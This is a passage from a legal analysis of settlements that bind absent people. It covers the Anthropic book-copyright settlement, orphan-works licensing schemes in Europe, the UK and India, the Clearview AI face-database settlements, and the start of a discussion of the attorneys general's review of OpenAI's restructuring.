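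Nguyen and Porter also expected any settlement to cover what the models produce as well as what goes into them. The Anthropic settlement did not, and it released no claims over later training either. This is only one case, but it suggests that plaintiffs' lawyers may be less keen to build a licensing system than Nguyen and Porter hoped. Some experts doubt that the courts could build one, warning that AI is changing faster than judges can rule (Ritti, 2026, *Effectiveness of US class copyright claims against AI called into question*).

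### Whether a settlement creates a market

Lou (2026), in *Representative Litigation Settlement Agreements in Artificial Intelligence Copyright Infringement Disputes*, argues that a settlement can affect whether training is fair use in later cases. The last of the four factors American judges weigh in deciding fair use is the effect of the copying on the market for the work, which can include lost licence fees. In 1994, an appeals court ruled against the oil company Texaco for photocopying journal articles, partly because publishers already had a workable way to license photocopies.

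Lou thinks the Anthropic settlement could do the same for training. A payment of about $3,000 a book sets a benchmark price, other companies start to treat paying as normal, and it becomes hard to argue that no market exists. Lou calls this "procedural market-making".

But the price Anthropic paid mostly reflects the damages it risked for piracy, not the price of a training licence, because Judge Alsup had already ruled that training was fair use. The argument can also be circular, because companies will pay for licences only if they think the law requires them. In June 2025, Alsup and Judge Vince Chhabria, who heard a similar case against Meta, both refused to count lost fees for training licences as market harm. Voluntary deals like HarperCollins's are better evidence of a market.

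The U.S. Copyright Office is closer to Lou's view. In a pre-publication report on AI training released in May 2025, the Office concluded that the fourth factor counts against unlicensed training where licences are available. It also concluded that where the barriers to licensing are insurmountable, there may be no market to harm, and the factor may favour fair use.

This gives a company a better fair use argument for an orphan work, such as a forgotten memoir, than for a current bestseller, because nobody can buy a licence from an owner who can't be found. A statute that let an organisation sell licences on behalf of missing owners would create a market for those licences and weaken the company's argument. Whoever writes the statute therefore partly decides whether missing owners should be paid.

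Lou's claim does better in politics than in court. Koopman (2026) reports in *Anthropic payout piles pressure on UK ministers in AI copyright row* that publishers used the settlement to press British ministers to require AI companies to license copyrighted work. An American settlement could therefore help change the law for British authors who were never in the class.

Lou recommends that China follow the Anthropic settlement in including everyone who doesn't opt out but paying only those who file claims. Chinese civil procedure law requires the people represented to consent to a settlement. Under Lou's proposal, courts would treat silence after notice as consent and hold hearings to check that the deal was fair. That would make large settlements possible, but a missing author would lose both her right to sue and her share of the money.

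### Authors who want open use

Before the Anthropic case settled, Authors Alliance's *What Happens if the AI Copyright Class Actions Settle?* warned that a few trade authors might represent the whole class. The three plaintiffs wrote fiction and popular non-fiction. The post argued that they had little in common with a typical historian or law professor, and that many class members, unlike the plaintiffs, might think training is fair use.

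Nguyen and Porter saw no sign of "a serious fissure among creators". Their evidence, that few creators had protested in favour of free training, is weak because people do not protest about a lawsuit they have not heard of. In the Google litigation, an appeals court thought a similar argument, about authors who benefited from the scanning, might carry some force.

This matters less when the settlement only pays for past piracy, because a scholar can take her $3,100 and still believe that training should be free. A paid licence for future training is more of a problem for her, because it strengthens the argument that everyone must pay, including a university that wants to train a small model on old journals.

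Opting out wouldn't help her, since it takes her book out of the licence instead of making it free. She could then give permission herself, but only if she still owns the rights, and many academics have signed theirs over to a publisher. It would be better if someone represented scholars in the talks and any owner could set a price of zero. But a scholar who cannot be found would still be treated as if she wanted payment.

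The Authors Alliance also worried about competition. If only the largest companies can afford to settle, each gets something like a compulsory licence that smaller rivals cannot buy. The Anthropic settlement mostly avoided this problem because it granted no licence, though it did remove a legal risk that a start-up might not be able to afford to settle. The kind of licence Nguyen and Porter want would bring the problem back unless the court made the same terms available to any developer. A judge can't easily do that, because the other developers are not parties to the case.

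### Private deals that work like laws

Afiesh (2026) argues more broadly in *The Pay-to-Train Paradigm* that private settlements are becoming a "shadow regulatory system" for AI. In his view, they set licence fees and restrictions on content that no legislature voted for, benefiting large copyright owners and leading AI companies and pushing smaller AI companies aside.

This fits confidential deals between companies better than class settlements. The terms of the Anthropic settlement are public, and the judge heard objections and cut the lawyers' fees. No outsider reviews an agreement between an AI company and a newspaper group. Such an agreement doesn't take away anyone else's legal claims, but in practice it binds a start-up that has to pay the same prices.

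Afiesh is also right that the benefits are uneven. The UK government cites research on deals announced between March 2023 and February 2025. News publishers accounted for 68 percent of them and academic publishers for 7 percent. Several groups representing individual creators told the government that their members could not license work to AI companies at all.

He considers three things Congress could do: declare training to be fair use, require transparency and an opt-out, or leave matters to private deals. Declaring training fair use would at least treat small and large developers alike. But a missing author would get nothing from any of the three. If training is fair use, nobody owes her a fee. She won't know to use an opt-out, and nobody can make a private deal with her. A statute can do better only if it requires someone to collect money and hold it for her.

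### Searching for one owner at a time

The oldest kind of orphan works law requires anyone who wants to use a work to first make a diligent search for its owner, in places such as library catalogues and the records of writers' societies. If the search fails, the law allows some use.

A 2012 European Union directive lets libraries, museums and similar bodies put orphan works online for public-interest purposes, and an owner who turns up can end the use and claim fair compensation. AI companies cannot rely on it. In the United Kingdom, anyone, including a business, can apply for a licence from the Intellectual Property Office, a government agency, which collects a fee and holds it for the owner. The licence lasts up to seven years and covers only the UK. In the United States, the Copyright Office recommended in 2015 limiting what owners can recover in court from someone who had searched diligently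 for them, but Congress has not passed such a law.

A diligent search is the most respectful of these arrangements to the owner, because it is the only one that tries to ask her before anyone uses her work. It is also far too slow and expensive for AI training. At the $1,000 a book that Samuelson cited for clearing rights, clearing a million books would cost $1 billion before any owner received a fee. If a licence to train on an old novel is worth $50, nobody will spend $1,000 looking for the novelist.

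### How an extended collective licence works

An extended collective licence is one that a rights organisation negotiates and a statute extends to copyright owners outside the organisation, who can usually opt out. Queen Mary University of London's slide deck *Extended Collective Licensing for AI Training* (2024) traces the idea to Sweden in the early 1960s. Swedish users of copyrighted works already had agreements with authors' organisations, but more and more owners did not belong to one. The other Nordic countries adopted the idea at about the same time, first for broadcasting, which let radio stations play music without checking whether every composer had joined.

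For AI training in a small country, it could work like this:

1. Authors and publishers join a collecting society, an organisation that licenses works and passes on the fees. The society must represent a substantial share of the owners. Suppose that its members own 150,000 of the country's 200,000 books still in copyright.
2. The society negotiates a licence with an AI company for $10 million a year, or $50 a book.
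3. The statute extends the licence to the other 50,000 books. Some countries require a minister's approval first.
4. The society must treat outsiders equally, so they also earn $50 a book.
5. Any outsider can take her books out of the licence.
6. The society sets aside $2.5 million a year for the outsiders and tries to find them. Under EU rules, once three years have passed since the end of the financial year in which it collected a fee, it can treat the money as undistributable if it has looked properly for the owner.

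This represents absent authors better than an opt-out settlement does, because the society's members are setting their own pay and equal treatment gives outsiders the same terms. The court in *Mullane* also excused weak notice because of a shared interest of this kind. The society can also sell the same licence to a second AI company, so the first gets no monopoly over orphan works.

Norway has used extended licensing for something close to what Google wanted to do. Its National Library gives readers in Norway online access to about 250,000 books published there before 2001. The library pays a collecting society for them, and copyright owners can withdraw their books.

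The outsiders' interests still differ from the members' in two ways. First, the members gain a little when the search for outside owners fails, because they usually have a say in how the society spends the unclaimed money. If the owners of half of the 50,000 outside books never come forward, that money comes to $1.25 million a year. Second, the people who run a society have strong reasons to make a deal, but some outsiders may dislike AI training so much that they would refuse any price, and equal terms do not help them.

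The model also depends on a good organisation. According to the Queen Mary slides, "First came the organisations, then the agreements, and after that the regulation". No society represents all the text, pictures, music and software that AI companies train on. Stephens, in *Using Copyrighted Content to Train AI*, lists Samuelson's doubts about collective licences for AI, including the breadth such a licence would need, the cost of running it, and whether the company should pay once or each time it uses a work. Stephens thinks Samuelson raises nearly every conceivable objection. But the breadth problem is serious, and is a reason to start with one kind of work, such as books, in one country.

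### The Soulier and Doke ruling

In 2012 France passed a law on books published there before 2001 that were no longer on sale. The national library listed such books in a public database. If neither the author nor the publisher objected within six months, an approved collecting society could license digital editions. Two writers, Marc Soulier and Sara Doke, challenged the rules in court.

In November 2016, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that EU copyright law did not allow the scheme. Authors must agree before others copy their work. The court accepted that this agreement can be implicit, but only if each author actually learns how others plan to use her book and how she can stop them. The French scheme had no way of informing authors individually. Some might never hear of it, so their silence could not count as consent. The court also objected that an author who wanted to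 leave later had to act together with her publisher or prove that she alone held the digital rights. In 2017, France's highest administrative court annulled parts of the scheme.

The ruling is stricter than *Mullane*, which allowed newspaper notice for people nobody could find. The European court's test would rule out licensing any orphan work through its author's silence, because nobody can individually inform an author who can't be found. The test seems right as an account of consent, but it leaves open whether something other than consent could justify a licence.

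Article 8 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive requires member states to let a sufficiently representative collecting society license out-of-commerce works, including those of non-members, to libraries, museums and archives for non-commercial use. Article 12 lets member states allow licences that cover non-members' works for other uses, if getting permission from each owner is so onerous and impractical that a deal is unlikely. The society must be representative and treat non-members equally, and non-members can withdraw their works at any time. It must publicise the licence beforehand but need not notify each owner. Legislators replaced the court's demand for individual notice with a rule closer to *Mullane*.

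### Extended licences for AI in Europe and America

An extended licence matters only if training needs permission. Axhamn (2025) explains in *Extended Collective Licensing for Use of Copyrighted Works for Machine Learning* that EU law gives owners control even over temporary copies, while the main international treaty is less clear. But Article 4 of the 2019 directive lets companies copy works for text and data mining, even commercially, if they have lawful access to the works and the owner has not reserved her rights.

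According to Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*, a national extended licence cannot override the exception that allows free mining, so it can cover only works whose owners have opted out. An untraceable author has probably never opted out. If she hasn't, a company can train on her book without paying, and the society has no licence to sell on her behalf. Extended licensing would therefore exclude most of the people it was meant to help.

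Spain published a draft decree for an extended AI licence in November 2024 and withdrew it two months later, after authors' organisations objected. The decree would have given developers ten working days to stop using a work after its owner opted out, but the draft did not specify how this would apply to models already on the market. In March 2026 the European Parliament called for voluntary collective licences instead. Wolters Kluwer points out that these cover only owners who know about them and choose to join.

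In its 2025 report, the U.S. Copyright Office also preferred to let voluntary licensing develop. It thought government intervention was premature, but suggested considering extended licences if the market failed for particular kinds of work. The Office had proposed a pilot for mass digitisation in 2015 but dropped it two years later because the interested groups could not agree.

A United Kingdom statute lets a representative society apply to a minister for approval to offer extended licences. The UK government reported in March 2026 that no such scheme was operating. It also dropped its preference for an opt-out exception for AI training, which most respondents to its consultation had rejected, and decided not to intervene in licensing for now. A House of Lords committee had just recommended a "licensing-first" approach, as Mishcon de Reya's *AI and copyright* (2026) describes.

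British publishers and authors are building a voluntary licence through the Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA). ALPSP (2025) presented it as an opportunity for owners who cannot negotiate directly with AI companies. The CLA first planned to launch it in the third quarter of 2025. Compare the Cloud's *Publishers launch collective AI licensing scheme* reports a first stage in which publishers opt in. A CLA witness told the UK Parliament that the licence would cover text only. Because the licence is opt-in, it excludes missing owners, which protects their rights but earns them no money.

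In August 2026, the government replied to Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights* by repeating that it would not change copyright law until it was confident that the changes would work. On October 13, the chair of a Commons committee asked which minister was now responsible for AI and copyright, and what the government was doing to support collective licensing (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026).

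### India's licence without an opt-out

An Indian government committee has proposed going further. Its working paper of December 8, 2025 recommends a mandatory licence, according to LiveLaw's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works*. AI developers could train on any work they can lawfully access, and copyright owners could not refuse. A new non-profit body would collect royalties for both members and non-members, according to LexisNexis' *DPIIT committee on AI and copyright suggests compromise position on data mining* (2025). A government-appointed committee would set the rates, and developers would pay only once they commercialised their models.

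According to Storyboard18, the committee had considered extended licences and found them inadequate. A mandatory licence gives developers more certainty because no owner can withdraw. A missing author also loses less under it than others do, since she would not have used an opt-out anyway. Authors who know about the licence and object to it lose the most.

Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's trade body and a member of the committee, dissented and preferred an exception with an opt-out (summarised in Intepat's *AI Training and Copyright in India*). Reddy (2026), in *Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright (Part 1)*, also favours an opt-out, with commercial licences for private datasets, and argues that the plan would slow innovation and fail creators. An opt-out would help attentive creators, but missing authors would receive no payment under it.

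International law may be a bigger obstacle. The Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, allows exceptions only in certain special cases that do not conflict with a work's normal exploitation or unreasonably harm the author's interests. Wolters Kluwer argues that a mandatory licence narrow enough to pass this test might be too narrow to help developers. An elected parliament has a better claim than a few plaintiffs to bind Indian authors, but the licence would also cover books by foreign authors, such as a novelist in Kenya, who have no vote in India.

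The plan is not law. Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported in October that a second paper, due by February, had still not appeared. The Delhi High Court has issued an interim order in the news agency ANI's suit against OpenAI, the first Indian decision to consider whether training infringes copyright. *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) calls the order a narrow escape for OpenAI. The Hindustan Times opinion article *No news content for AI-training without licences* (2026) warns developers not to read too much into it before the final decision.

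### One missing author under four rules

Suppose Nora Hale published a novel in 1995 with a small press. She then moved abroad, and the press later closed. An AI company wants to start training on the novel in 2027, and a fair fee is $50 a year. Nobody can find her until she turns up in 2036, the tenth year, when the fees come to $500.

| Rule | Who decides | Who holds the money | What she finds in year ten |
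|---|---|---|---|
| Diligent search, as in the UK | A government agency, after a failed search | The agency, for eight years | The fee may be gone, but the licence has expired |
| Extended licence, under EU rules on unclaimed fees | A collecting society and the company | The society, for at least three years | About $200, and she can leave |
| Mandatory licence, as India proposes | Parliament, with a committee setting the rate | A national royalty body | Whatever the law has kept for her, and she cannot leave |
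| Opt-out settlement, paid out like Anthropic's | Class lawyers and the company, with a judge's approval | A settlement fund, for months | Nothing from the fund |

Under the diligent-search rule, the company pays $350 in advance for a seven-year licence, if the agency is willing to license training. The agency can spend unclaimed fees after eight years, so Hale may be a year too late to claim the money. But the search would cost more than the licence, so the company would probably have left her novel out rather than apply, and she would still have all her rights.

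The extended licence pays her for 2033 to 2036. The society could already have treated the $300 from the first six years as undistributable, though national law may give her longer to claim it. If the society kept the money for ten years, she would get the full $500, and the other members would only have to wait longer to spend it. The society should also have someone whose only job is to look after outsiders, and who has a say in how hard it searches for them and what happens to unclaimed fees.

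A mandatory licence could pay the author just as much if the law kept the money for her as long. But if she objects to AI training on her novel, she could not stop developers from using it to train the next model.

If the settlement covered only past copying, as Anthropic's did, she keeps her claims over later training, though she would have to sue within the time limit and might lose on fair use. If it also licensed future training on Nguyen and Porter's terms, she could leave in 2036, but other authors would already have received her share of any money paid out at the start.

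None of the four rules would remove her novel from models that companies had already trained on it, so if she would have refused, only leaving the book out in 2027 would have protected her.

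## The Clearview AI settlements and people in a face database

Authors in the Anthropic case could look up their books on a list, but people whose faces a company has copied usually have no such list to check. Clearview AI, which Hoan Ton-That and Richard Schwartz founded in 2017, sells a search engine for faces. Its software collects photographs from public websites such as Facebook, Venmo and news sites, and turns the geometry of each face into numbers that a computer can compare. A police officer who uploads a picture of a stranger gets back other pictures of the same person, with links to the pages they came from. Those pages may reveal the stranger's name, friends or politics.

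The database held about three billion images in early 2020, and the National Law Review has since put it at more than 60 billion. Clearview did not tell the people pictured that it had their images. Someone who never posts pictures may be in the database because a friend or an employer posted one. Joshua De Leon, a Californian, knew that others had put pictures of him online without telling him, but he could say only that he believed he was in the database (McCoy and Bedi, *Objection to the Proposed Class Action Settlement*, 2024). The Vermont Attorney General alleges that the company also collected images of children's faces (*Attorney General Clark Refiles Lawsuit Against Clearview AI*, 2025).

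A *New York Times* article in January 2020 made Clearview widely known and set off lawsuits across the country. The strongest suits relied on the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which requires a private company to get a person's written consent before collecting measurements of her face. If the company violates this rule, she can sue for $1,000 if it was negligent and $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally.

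### What six organisations won for everyone

In May 2020 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and five other organisations sued Clearview in an Illinois state court. They sued on behalf of their own members and clients, who included survivors of domestic violence, sex workers and immigrants. They did not bring a class action. The two sides settled two years later.

Under the ACLU's *Settlement Agreement & Release*, Clearview may not give private companies or individuals anywhere in the United States access to its database unless it follows the Illinois law or fits one of that law's exceptions. One exception lets it serve banks, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Clearview AI agrees to limit sales of its facial recognition database*. Clearview also may not serve police or other state and local agencies in Illinois until May 2027. Illinois residents can send the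 company a photograph of themselves and ask it to block search results that show them. Clearview agreed to spend $50,000 on advertising this option, which is less than half a cent per resident.

A woman in Ohio who had never heard of the case gained something from it, because a stalker or a nosy employer could no longer get a Clearview search of her face. She also lost no legal claim, because the six organisations promised only for themselves not to sue over the same practices in future. The tests from *Shutts* protect people from losing a claim, so they did not apply to her. It is hard to see why anyone should have needed her permission, just as a neighbour who persuades a factory to stop polluting a river doesn't need permission from everyone downstream.

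But she does not control the benefit. Only the parties may enforce the agreement or ask a court to change it, so if Clearview starts selling to private detectives, she depends on the ACLU to notice and go back to court. The nationwide ban can also end if a new law allows private sales. The organisations also chose which protections to bargain for. The agreement expressly leaves Clearview free to work for federal agencies and for police outside Illinois, so it did little for an immigrant in Texas who worried more about federal agents than about shops.

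The deal also made it harder for others to win more protection. In the later class action, an appeals court found that it had "blunted the Class's strongest claims for injunctive relief", meaning a court order limiting what Clearview does. An Illinois resident who wanted Clearview to stop using her face altogether still had her claim, but a judge could now reply that she already had most of the protection her state's law offered. The settlement helped her, but in practice it also bound her. That seems acceptable in exchange for a quick ban on private sales, since she could still sue. The settlement would have been fairer if the people protected by the ban could enforce it too.

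### A stake in the company instead of cash

The private lawsuits went to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, in Chicago, where judges combined eleven of them. The court's *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2025) describes the resulting class as everyone who had lived in the United States between July 1, 2017 and June 21, 2024 and whose face was or had been in the database. People who had lived in Illinois, California, New York or Virginia also belonged to a subclass for their state.

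Everyone else had only weak claims, mainly for unjust enrichment, which requires a company to hand over money it unfairly made at someone's expense. The rules on unjust enrichment differ from state to state, and nobody pointed to a class action in which this argument had won an order against the use of biometric data.

Clearview did not have the money to settle in the usual way. Wayne Andersen, a retired federal judge, mediated talks in 2022 that failed because the plaintiffs wanted a large payment and Clearview said it could not make one. Andersen, who saw the company's accounts, doubted it could afford to finish a trial. In their request for approval of the settlement, the plaintiffs wrote that Clearview and the class were "trapped together on a sinking ship". If the company went bankrupt, some lenders with rights over its technology would be paid before the class.

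When the talks resumed in 2023, both sides accepted that the class would have to take a share of the company. They agreed on a payment equal to 23 percent of Clearview's value, which new investment could dilute as it would the founders' shares. The class would not get the money until one of four things happened:

- Clearview sold shares to the public.
- Another company bought it or merged with it.
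- A settlement master, a retired judge acting for the class, sold the class's right to the payment.
- The settlement master demanded cash instead, equal to 17 percent of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's approval. He had until September 30, 2027 to do so.

Unlike Fibreboard's limited fund, this arrangement did not depend on the parties treating an agreed sum as all the money available, and class members could opt out. Twenty-three percent was also a large share compared with the $650 million Facebook paid over similar claims in Illinois, which was less than 1 percent of Facebook's market value.

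### Notice to people on no list

Anthropic's settlement administrator could write to the owners of nearly every listed book, but Clearview's could write to nobody because Clearview had no names or addresses to go with its faces. Following the links in Clearview's search results might have revealed many of the names, but that would have meant running a face search on most of the country, which is what the plaintiffs were complaining about.

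The administrator set up a website and a telephone line, bought advertisements on social media and search engines, and sent a press release to about 5,000 news outlets. The online advertisements appeared more than 372 million times in six weeks. The sponsored search results, shown only to people already searching for something related, appeared 23,714 times. The administrator estimated that the campaign reached about 70 percent of American adults an average of 2.6 times each.

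Counting people as "reached" is generous, because it includes anyone who scrolled past an advertisement. One objector, Lee, told the court that neither she nor four people she knew had seen any of the notices, and asked for a letter to every address in the country. De Leon's lawyers complained that the banner advertisements did not explain what Clearview had done. Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman replied that a rule requiring more would make nationwide class actions impossible when nobody knows who the members are.

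She was probably right that no better method of giving notice was affordable. But the court in *Mullane* accepted weak notice because the people affected shared an interest, and people in Illinois and Ohio did not share one here because they were dividing the same money.

The administrator expected between 65,000 and 125,000 valid claims. Only 1,008 people opted out and sixteen objected, which Coleman called remarkably little opposition for so large a class. In one place she gave 65,000 to 125,000 as the size of the class, but elsewhere she wrote that it covered most of the country. If the class has 250 million members, about four in a million opted out and perhaps one in 2,500 would have claimed. The rates are probably this low mostly because people had not heard of the settlement or did not think it concerned them.

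### What a face was worth

The parties valued Clearview at $225 million in January 2024, so 23 percent was worth $51.75 million. The lawyers were to receive 39.1 percent of that, or $20.2 million. About $31.5 million would be left after the lawyers' share and payments of up to $1,500 to each of the four class representatives, before other costs.

An equal split would pay $252 each to 125,000 claimants, $485 each to 65,000, or 13 cents each to all 250 million class members. The payments look reasonable only because very few class members were expected to claim.

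The settlement did not split the money equally, however. Claimants from Illinois would get ten shares each, those from the other three named states five, and everyone else one. Suppose 100,000 people claimed, roughly in proportion to the states' populations:

| Where the claimant lived | Claimants | Shares each | Payment each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 4,000 | 10 | $1,459 |
| California, New York or Virginia | 20,000 | 5 | $729 |
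| Anywhere else in the country | 76,000 | 1 | $146 |

The cash option is harder to value. Clearview would need about $304 million in revenue between March 2025 and September 2027 for it to match the $51.75 million. Ton-That told a magazine in 2024 that Clearview might reach $1 billion or more a year within five or ten years, but a founder's hopes are a poor basis for a settlement. The appeals court later noted that Coleman had not examined the revenue statements that Andersen had seen, so absent class members were relying on figures that the judge responsible for protecting them had not checked.

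### "I don't care if Clearview goes bankrupt"

The settlement placed no new limits on Clearview's business. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, acting for the public in their states, told Coleman that this made it unfair. Clearview opposed their brief, arguing that the deadline for objections had passed. According to Biometric Update's *AGs from 22 states and DC oppose Clearview’s biometric data privacy settlement*, the states replied that the deadline did not apply to them because they were not class members. Coleman let them file the brief.

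They also thought the payment was too speculative, because class members might give up their claims and get nothing. On appeal, 24 states and the District suggested that Clearview should at least have to let anyone in the country opt out of its database (Biometric Update's *No end in sight for Clearview’s US biometric data privacy lawsuits*).

Coleman replied that the claims gave her no basis for a nationwide order. The Illinois law did not cover conduct outside Illinois, the other state laws had not been tested in face recognition cases, and the ACLU had already obtained most of what Illinois law allowed. If the class went to trial, it would probably bankrupt Clearview and collect little or nothing. She thought legislatures should decide whether to allow such databases, and pointed out that Clearview already offered an opt-out in twelve states, including several that had passed privacy laws.

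This is a good answer to someone who wants money but a weaker one to Lee, who wrote, "Simply put, I don't care if Clearview goes bankrupt," because she wanted the company's conduct to stop. De Leon's lawyers likewise argued that letting the company fail might do more for the class than saving it. They also doubted the existing opt-outs. According to McCoy and Bedi, testimony from Clearview's general counsel showed that the company kept data that people had asked it to delete.

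But bankruptcy might not have ended the searches, because the lenders with rights over Clearview's technology could have taken it over or sold it. A lawyer for the whole class also could not have satisfied every objector. The states said they did not want to stop the police from using the database, while De Leon's lawyers objected to police use in particular.

People who wanted to keep fighting Clearview could opt out of the settlement if they heard of that right in time, and two advocacy groups urged them to do so (Biometric Update's *Rights groups urge Clearview plaintiffs to opt out of settlement*). The plaintiffs in a separate California case, *Renderos v. Clearview AI*, are seeking a court order against the company, with a jury trial scheduled for March 1, 2027. Californians who stayed in the settlement class by doing nothing risked losing the chance to bring a similar claim.

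### Nobody spoke for most of the country

Two members of the nationwide class, Robert Weissman and Rick Claypool, appealed to the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, with lawyers from the consumer group Public Citizen. At the hearing in January 2026, the judges had misgivings about the settlement but pressed the objectors to say what would be fair, given the risk that Clearview would go bankrupt (Bott 2026, *7th Circ. Weighs 'Unprecedented' Clearview AI Privacy Deal*). On July 13, the court set aside the settlement's approval.

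Judge Hamilton (2026), in *In re Clearview AI*, wrote that a settlement could be fair without an injunction and could pay the class with a stake in the company. This settlement was flawed because every class representative who approved it came from one of the four favoured states. They also belonged to the nationwide class, but they had more to gain from a high payment for their own state than from a fair payment for people in Ohio.

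In the example above, halving the favoured states' shares would raise an Ohioan's payment from $146 to $216 and cut an Illinois claimant's from $1,459 to $1,079. Nobody in the talks had a reason to ask for this change. The Illinois claims were stronger, so equal shares would have been unfair too, but the ratio did not have to be ten to one. Hamilton wrote that without separate representation, the court could not tell whether the ratio was reasonable. He relied on *Amchem* and on the freelancers' case, where the writers whose claims were worth least had also lacked their own representative.

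The representatives' history was also worrying. None of the eight original class representatives accepted the settlement. Lead class counsel suggested that they refused because of disagreements over strategy, since their lawyers had variously proposed settling for an injunction alone, litigating until Clearview went bankrupt, or pursuing its customers. By then, a lawyer had left the firm and taken those clients with him. The firm found four new representatives, who joined the case in May 2024, months after the parties had agreed on the 23 percent.

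Coleman had found that the four represented the class adequately. Hamilton called the replacement a potential "red flag" and told Coleman to consider the reasons for it if the parties settle again. A representative's refusal doesn't protect absent people if counsel can replace that representative with someone who agrees.

The case returned to the Chicago court, so class members keep their claims unless a judge approves another settlement. The parties can change the terms. If they keep them, Hamilton wants Coleman to examine Clearview's finances herself. The nationwide class will need its own representative and lawyer, but it won't need separate ones for each state.

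### When victims profit from the harm

A new representative may solve the problem of dividing the money, but the payments would still depend on Clearview's success. If the company sold twice as many searches and its value doubled, the average payment to 100,000 claimants would rise from $315 to about $630. If Congress banned its business, the payment might fall to zero. The settlement would therefore give people who sued over surveillance a financial interest in Clearview doing more of it.

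In *Injury Equity*, Schaack (2025) calls this kind of agreement a "future stakes settlement" and expects more of them as start-ups threaten bankruptcy. Class actions are supposed to compensate people and discourage companies from harming others, and a future stake may fail at both. Schaack proposes that judges presume such settlements unacceptable unless the parties show otherwise. Judges would also examine the forecasts closely, require protection for the value of the stake, and take the moral conflict into account.

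In some older cases, victims also received part of the company that harmed them, for example through trusts for asbestos victims. But most asbestos companies had already stopped selling asbestos, so those victims stood to gain from sales of other products. A Clearview class member gains when Clearview sells more searches of faces like hers.

For an ordinary claimant, the conflict may not matter much, since few people would support mass surveillance for $315. It matters more for the lawyers, whose fee would be worth about 9 percent of the company. They would be paid only when the class was, and Hamilton contrasted this with an earlier settlement in which legal and administrative costs might have used up the whole fund. But because their fee depends on Clearview's value, the lawyers who know most about the company have a reason not to want new lawsuits or stricter laws. The settlement master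 would have a similar problem, because he must get a good price for the class's stake and would have no power to limit how Clearview uses the photographs.

The people who filed no claim would be worst off, because they would lose their legal claims and remain in the database while a growing Clearview paid other people. Hamilton mentions Schaack's idea of a market in which class members could sell their shares to each other. That would help claimants who were uneasy about owning part of Clearview, but not people who had never heard of the settlement.

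A nationwide opt-out would help some of them, because they could use it whenever they learned about Clearview, even years later. Requiring Clearview to ask first would better protect people who never found out, but Clearview would be much less likely to agree, since it could hardly ask billions of strangers. A representative for the nationwide class might reasonably give up some of each claimant's $146 for an opt-out that everyone could use. The four representatives from the favoured states had less reason to make that trade, because the people they represented had more money at stake and those in Illinois, California and Virginia could already opt out.

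## OpenAI's restructuring and the attorneys general

Most of the country had no representative in the Clearview talks. OpenAI's restructuring affected even more people, because OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work, benefits all of humanity. In October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose a plan that weakened the charity's control over its business. Apart from OpenAI's directors, they were the only people in the negotiations with a duty to the public.

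### Who can hold a charity to its purpose

A charity must use its assets for its stated purpose, but this duty has little force unless someone can sue when the charity breaches it. Suppose a donor leaves $1 million to buy books for a town library, and the trustees spend it on a boat. The town's readers are harmed, but none of them owned the money, and if every reader could sue, the library might have to spend later gifts on legal fees. American law therefore generally leaves enforcement to the attorney general, the state's chief lawyer. A charity's own directors can usually sue too, and sometimes a donor can.

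OpenAI answered to two of these officials, both elected. Kathy Jennings was attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI had incorporated. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), she represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity". Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, had authority because state law requires him to protect charitable assets held in California, even if the charity incorporated elsewhere.

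The public had a lot to lose in a restructuring. Since 2019 OpenAI had raised money through a subsidiary that the charity controlled, and the subsidiary's operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit. OpenAI had also capped investors' returns, and any profit above the caps belonged to the charity, which would govern any AGI that OpenAI built. A restructuring could remove all of this without taking a legal claim from any individual, so it could bind most people only in practice, not in law.

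### A year of talks and letters

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to move its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The charity that controlled OpenAI would have kept some shares but lost control, and would have run programmes in health care, education and science. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had already opened a review that October. She hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company. The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025) reports that the office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was also investigating and had asked how OpenAI planned to move assets out of the charity.

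People outside the talks could only write letters. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations sent Bonta a *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), arguing that OpenAI had let private investors profit from charitable assets. The same month, the coalition Not For Private Gain (2025) asked both attorneys general to stop the restructuring. More than thirty experts signed its letter, including nine former OpenAI employees, whom Goldman (2025) lists in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*.

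On May 5 OpenAI announced that the charity would stay in control after all. Jennings's office credits "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. The letters had arrived only weeks before, and outsiders can't easily tell how much they influenced the decision.

A week later Not For Private Gain (2025) pointed out that "control" might not mean much, because the directors of a public benefit corporation normally have to weigh profit against the mission, whoever appoints them. The coalition asked the attorneys general to make the company's directors put the mission first, and to give the charity enough power to enforce that duty, including by firing directors and executives.

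OpenAI could talk to the attorneys general as well as write to them. In its May reply to the petition, OpenAI (2025) referred to matters it had already "discussed in detail" with Bonta's office. WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* reports that the two attorneys general met OpenAI's lawyers in September and then warned the company about the safety of ChatGPT for children and teenagers. The attorneys general announced their decisions on October 28.

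### What the agreements require

The charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, a stake worth about $130 billion. It also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within fifteen years.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the conditions, and Delaware's are much the same:

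- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security questions, the directors may consider only the mission and must ignore the shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. Its chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board.
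- Within a year, at least one more director had to serve only on the foundation's board.
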